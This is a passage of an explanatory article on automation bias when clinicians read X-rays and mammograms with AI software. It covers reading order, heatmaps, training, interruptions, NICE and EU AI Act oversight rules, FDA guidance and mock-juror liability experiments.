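If a check is added that catches 90% of misses before they do any harm, finding the fracture on the first look is worth only a tenth as much. The clinician should then stop after 12 seconds and will miss 28% of fractures. The check catches 90% of those, which leaves about 3% missed, the same as without the check. The whole benefit goes to patients in the waiting room, who gain 22 seconds per X-ray.

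A clinician who overrates the check may stop looking too soon. If the check actually catches only 70% of misses, stopping after 12 seconds leaves more than 8% of fractures undiscovered, about three times as many as with no check.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers behave like this. The closest evidence concerns people who read second. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when a wrong first opinion came from software as when it came from a person. That suggests readers can stay alert to software's mistakes, but it doesn't show how first readers behave when they expect a person or software to read the image after them.

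Emergency clinicians may already have adjusted to being checked, because a radiologist has always reviewed their X-rays afterwards, so adding a software check might change little. It could even make them more careful if they knew the hospital would record every disagreement.

A department could find out by running the check in alternate weeks and comparing the first reports that clinicians recorded before any query. Independent experts would need to re-read a sample from both kinds of week. Otherwise the department would count only the misses that the software could find.

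### Explanations, warnings and training

Pesapane and colleagues also tested whether explanations help. In a third round, the radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the software's output. The share of readings in which they followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first, but each experience group had only two people.

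The raw percentages roughly halved, but the researchers' adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 implies a smaller fall of about a third, from 36.1% to about 24%. The heatmap round always came last, at least a month after the round without heatmaps, so the radiologists may have become warier of the software by then.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They altered the recommendation, but the heatmap came from a model that had analysed the mammogram. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, some would have contradicted the altered advice and exposed the error. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support it. Pesapane warns that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive". A bright patch over a harmless shadow, for example, could make a false alarm more convincing.

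Heatmaps seem even less likely to help when the software misses a fracture, because it has no suspicious area to highlight and a blank overlay could reassure the clinician further. Fracture software already draws boxes around its findings, so a heatmap might give an emergency clinician little new information.

Warnings to check automated advice have a poor record. Most of the medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues missed the dangerous drug when the prescribing alerts were wrong, even though the researchers had told them always to check. Every student got the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. But Lyell and colleagues also write that earlier attempts to make people verify automated advice have had limited success.

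The evidence for training is thin. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* credits Bernstein and colleagues with finding that trained readers who expect errors are less influenced by wrong results. However, their experiment with fake software compared ways of presenting the results and did not compare trained readers with untrained ones.

Training emergency clinicians on real X-rays where they and the software disagreed is, in principle, more promising than a general warning. AuntMinnieEurope mentions such training as part of a safer routine, though Pesapane and colleagues did not test it. A monthly set of these X-rays would give clinicians some of the feedback they usually lack. The set should include cases where both were wrong, or clinicians would learn that either they or the software must be right.

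### Changing the conditions

Other remedies try to give the reader more time or fewer interruptions without changing the software. Yee's *Frequent interruptions bedevil on-call radiologists* describes three changes that Yu and colleagues' department in San Francisco made after counting its telephone calls. The department placed medical students in the reading room to screen calls, opened a second reading room next to the emergency department for busy periods, and gave referring doctors electronic access to preliminary reports. Staff thought interruptions had become less frequent, but the department did not yet have enough data to confirm this and did not report whether errors fell.

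Call screening could save the radiologist about 30 minutes a night if students dealt with half of the roughly 40 calls that came in, at a minute and a half each. Its effect on errors is harder to predict. If calls caused the discrepancies in Balint and colleagues' study, removing two calls an hour would cut the odds of a major discrepancy by about 20%. If busy hours caused both the calls and the discrepancies, screening would reduce errors much less.

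A student may also not know which calls matter. A doctor's call to say the patient has suddenly become drowsy should get through, because it could change how the radiologist reads the scan. The hospital could test call screening the way the Leipzig hospital tested its software, by providing a screener every second night and comparing the discrepancies.

The second reading room could help or harm scrutiny. It brings the radiologist closer to the doctors who know the patients, which may make conversations quicker and the clinical details better. But it also makes it easier for those doctors to walk in and interrupt.

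None of the studies described here tested a workload limit or protected reading time. The indirect evidence for a limit is mixed. Radiologists missed more when researchers made them read CT scans at double speed, but Bechtold and colleagues found no significant link between errors and the number of scans read that day. A fixed maximum would be hard to justify from these results.

A hospital that sets a limit also has to decide who reads the remaining images. If nobody does, the limit protects patients at the front of the queue but leaves those behind them worse off. An extra reader is more useful. In the earlier queueing example with five scans an hour, a second radiologist sharing the queue would cut the average wait from 50 minutes to about two minutes. The wait would fall by less in a short rush, but neither radiologist would need to hurry as much.

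Protected reading time makes most sense for long examinations, because an interruption is much more likely during a ten-minute CT reading than during a one-minute look at a wrist X-ray. For the X-ray, colleagues may only need to wait until the clinician looks up from the screen.

### What the guidance and the law require

In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows the NHS to use BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert for two years while their makers collect more evidence. A fifth program, qMSK, is for research only because NICE found no studies comparing clinicians' readings with and without it.

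NICE considers the clinical risk low because the software adds to standard care and a radiologist or radiographer still writes the definitive report. It also recognises that widespread use could lead to over-reliance, loss of skill and less scrutiny for conditions other than fractures. It says clinicians could reduce this risk by interpreting the X-ray before viewing the software's result.

That is a suggestion, not a condition of use. The conditions concern regulatory approval and collecting evidence. NICE says hospitals need clear local protocols for disagreements between the clinician and the software, but it lets hospitals decide what to put in them. It asks for evidence on missed conditions other than fractures, which is valuable because most studies ignore them, but it does not ask for a comparison of reading orders. The SAMURAI-Fracture trial will not provide that comparison either,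 because its clinicians can see the boxes alongside the original image from the start.

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

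The prescribing experiment suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 14 does not specify whether a clinician should read the image first. For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. It has no equivalent requirement for medical images.

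The oversight rule will not apply to fracture software for almost two years. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical software counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. Lawmakers rejected the industry's request for a separate route for medical devices but postponed the date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. The date for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027.

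Even then, the duties may change. Taylor Wessing expects the Commission to gain the power to limit requirements that medical device law already covers. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Commission must adopt further legislation on how the Act applies to medical devices.

Time pressure matters more under American rules, but not for fracture software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on which decision-support programs are not regulated as medical devices, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, a program must meet four criteria. Under the previous version, a program intended for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third. The new version mostly drops that rule and treats urgency as a factor in the fourth, which concerns whether clinicians can independently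 review the basis of a recommendation. According to an article on Mondaq, the agency made the change because automation bias is more likely when clinicians lack time to consider other information. The National Law Review notes that the old rule remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software for analysing medical images fails the first criterion, so a fracture program remains a medical device however urgent the decision. The change matters more for programs that work from written records, where the agency has in effect accepted that a busy clinician is a weaker check on software than an unhurried one.

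### How jurors judge one reading or two

Fear of a lawsuit may influence reading order more than any of these rules. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that software had correctly flagged on a CT scan. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

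Jurors read one of two versions of a case, and in both the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the software and then again with it. Among jurors given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (about 75%) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those given the two-reading version.

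Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan once than against one who had read it twice. The increase was 41%, or 22 percentage points, and the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 points. More than half of the jurors still sided against the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

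The experiment measured blame rather than accuracy. The second reading did not help the patient, so the jurors were apparently giving credit for the effort. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who worked on both this experiment and the one with fake software, describes the choice as a trade-off between reading time and liability. If a department adopts two readings for legal reasons, the first could become a hurried look done mainly for the record.

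Liability also affects what a clinician does after seeing the software's result. In earlier work with the same hypothetical case, the researchers found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who agreed with the software than one who disagreed with it. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, says that such attitudes discourage radiologists from disagreeing, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The same attitudes could make accepting "no finding" on a doubtful wrist image legally safer for the clinician but not safer for the patient.

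Telling jurors how often the software was wrong made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. A hospital that measures its software's error rate could therefore use the figure both to teach clinicians when to disagree and to defend them when they do. But these results come from hypothetical American cases. In England a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, and may weigh a second reading differently.
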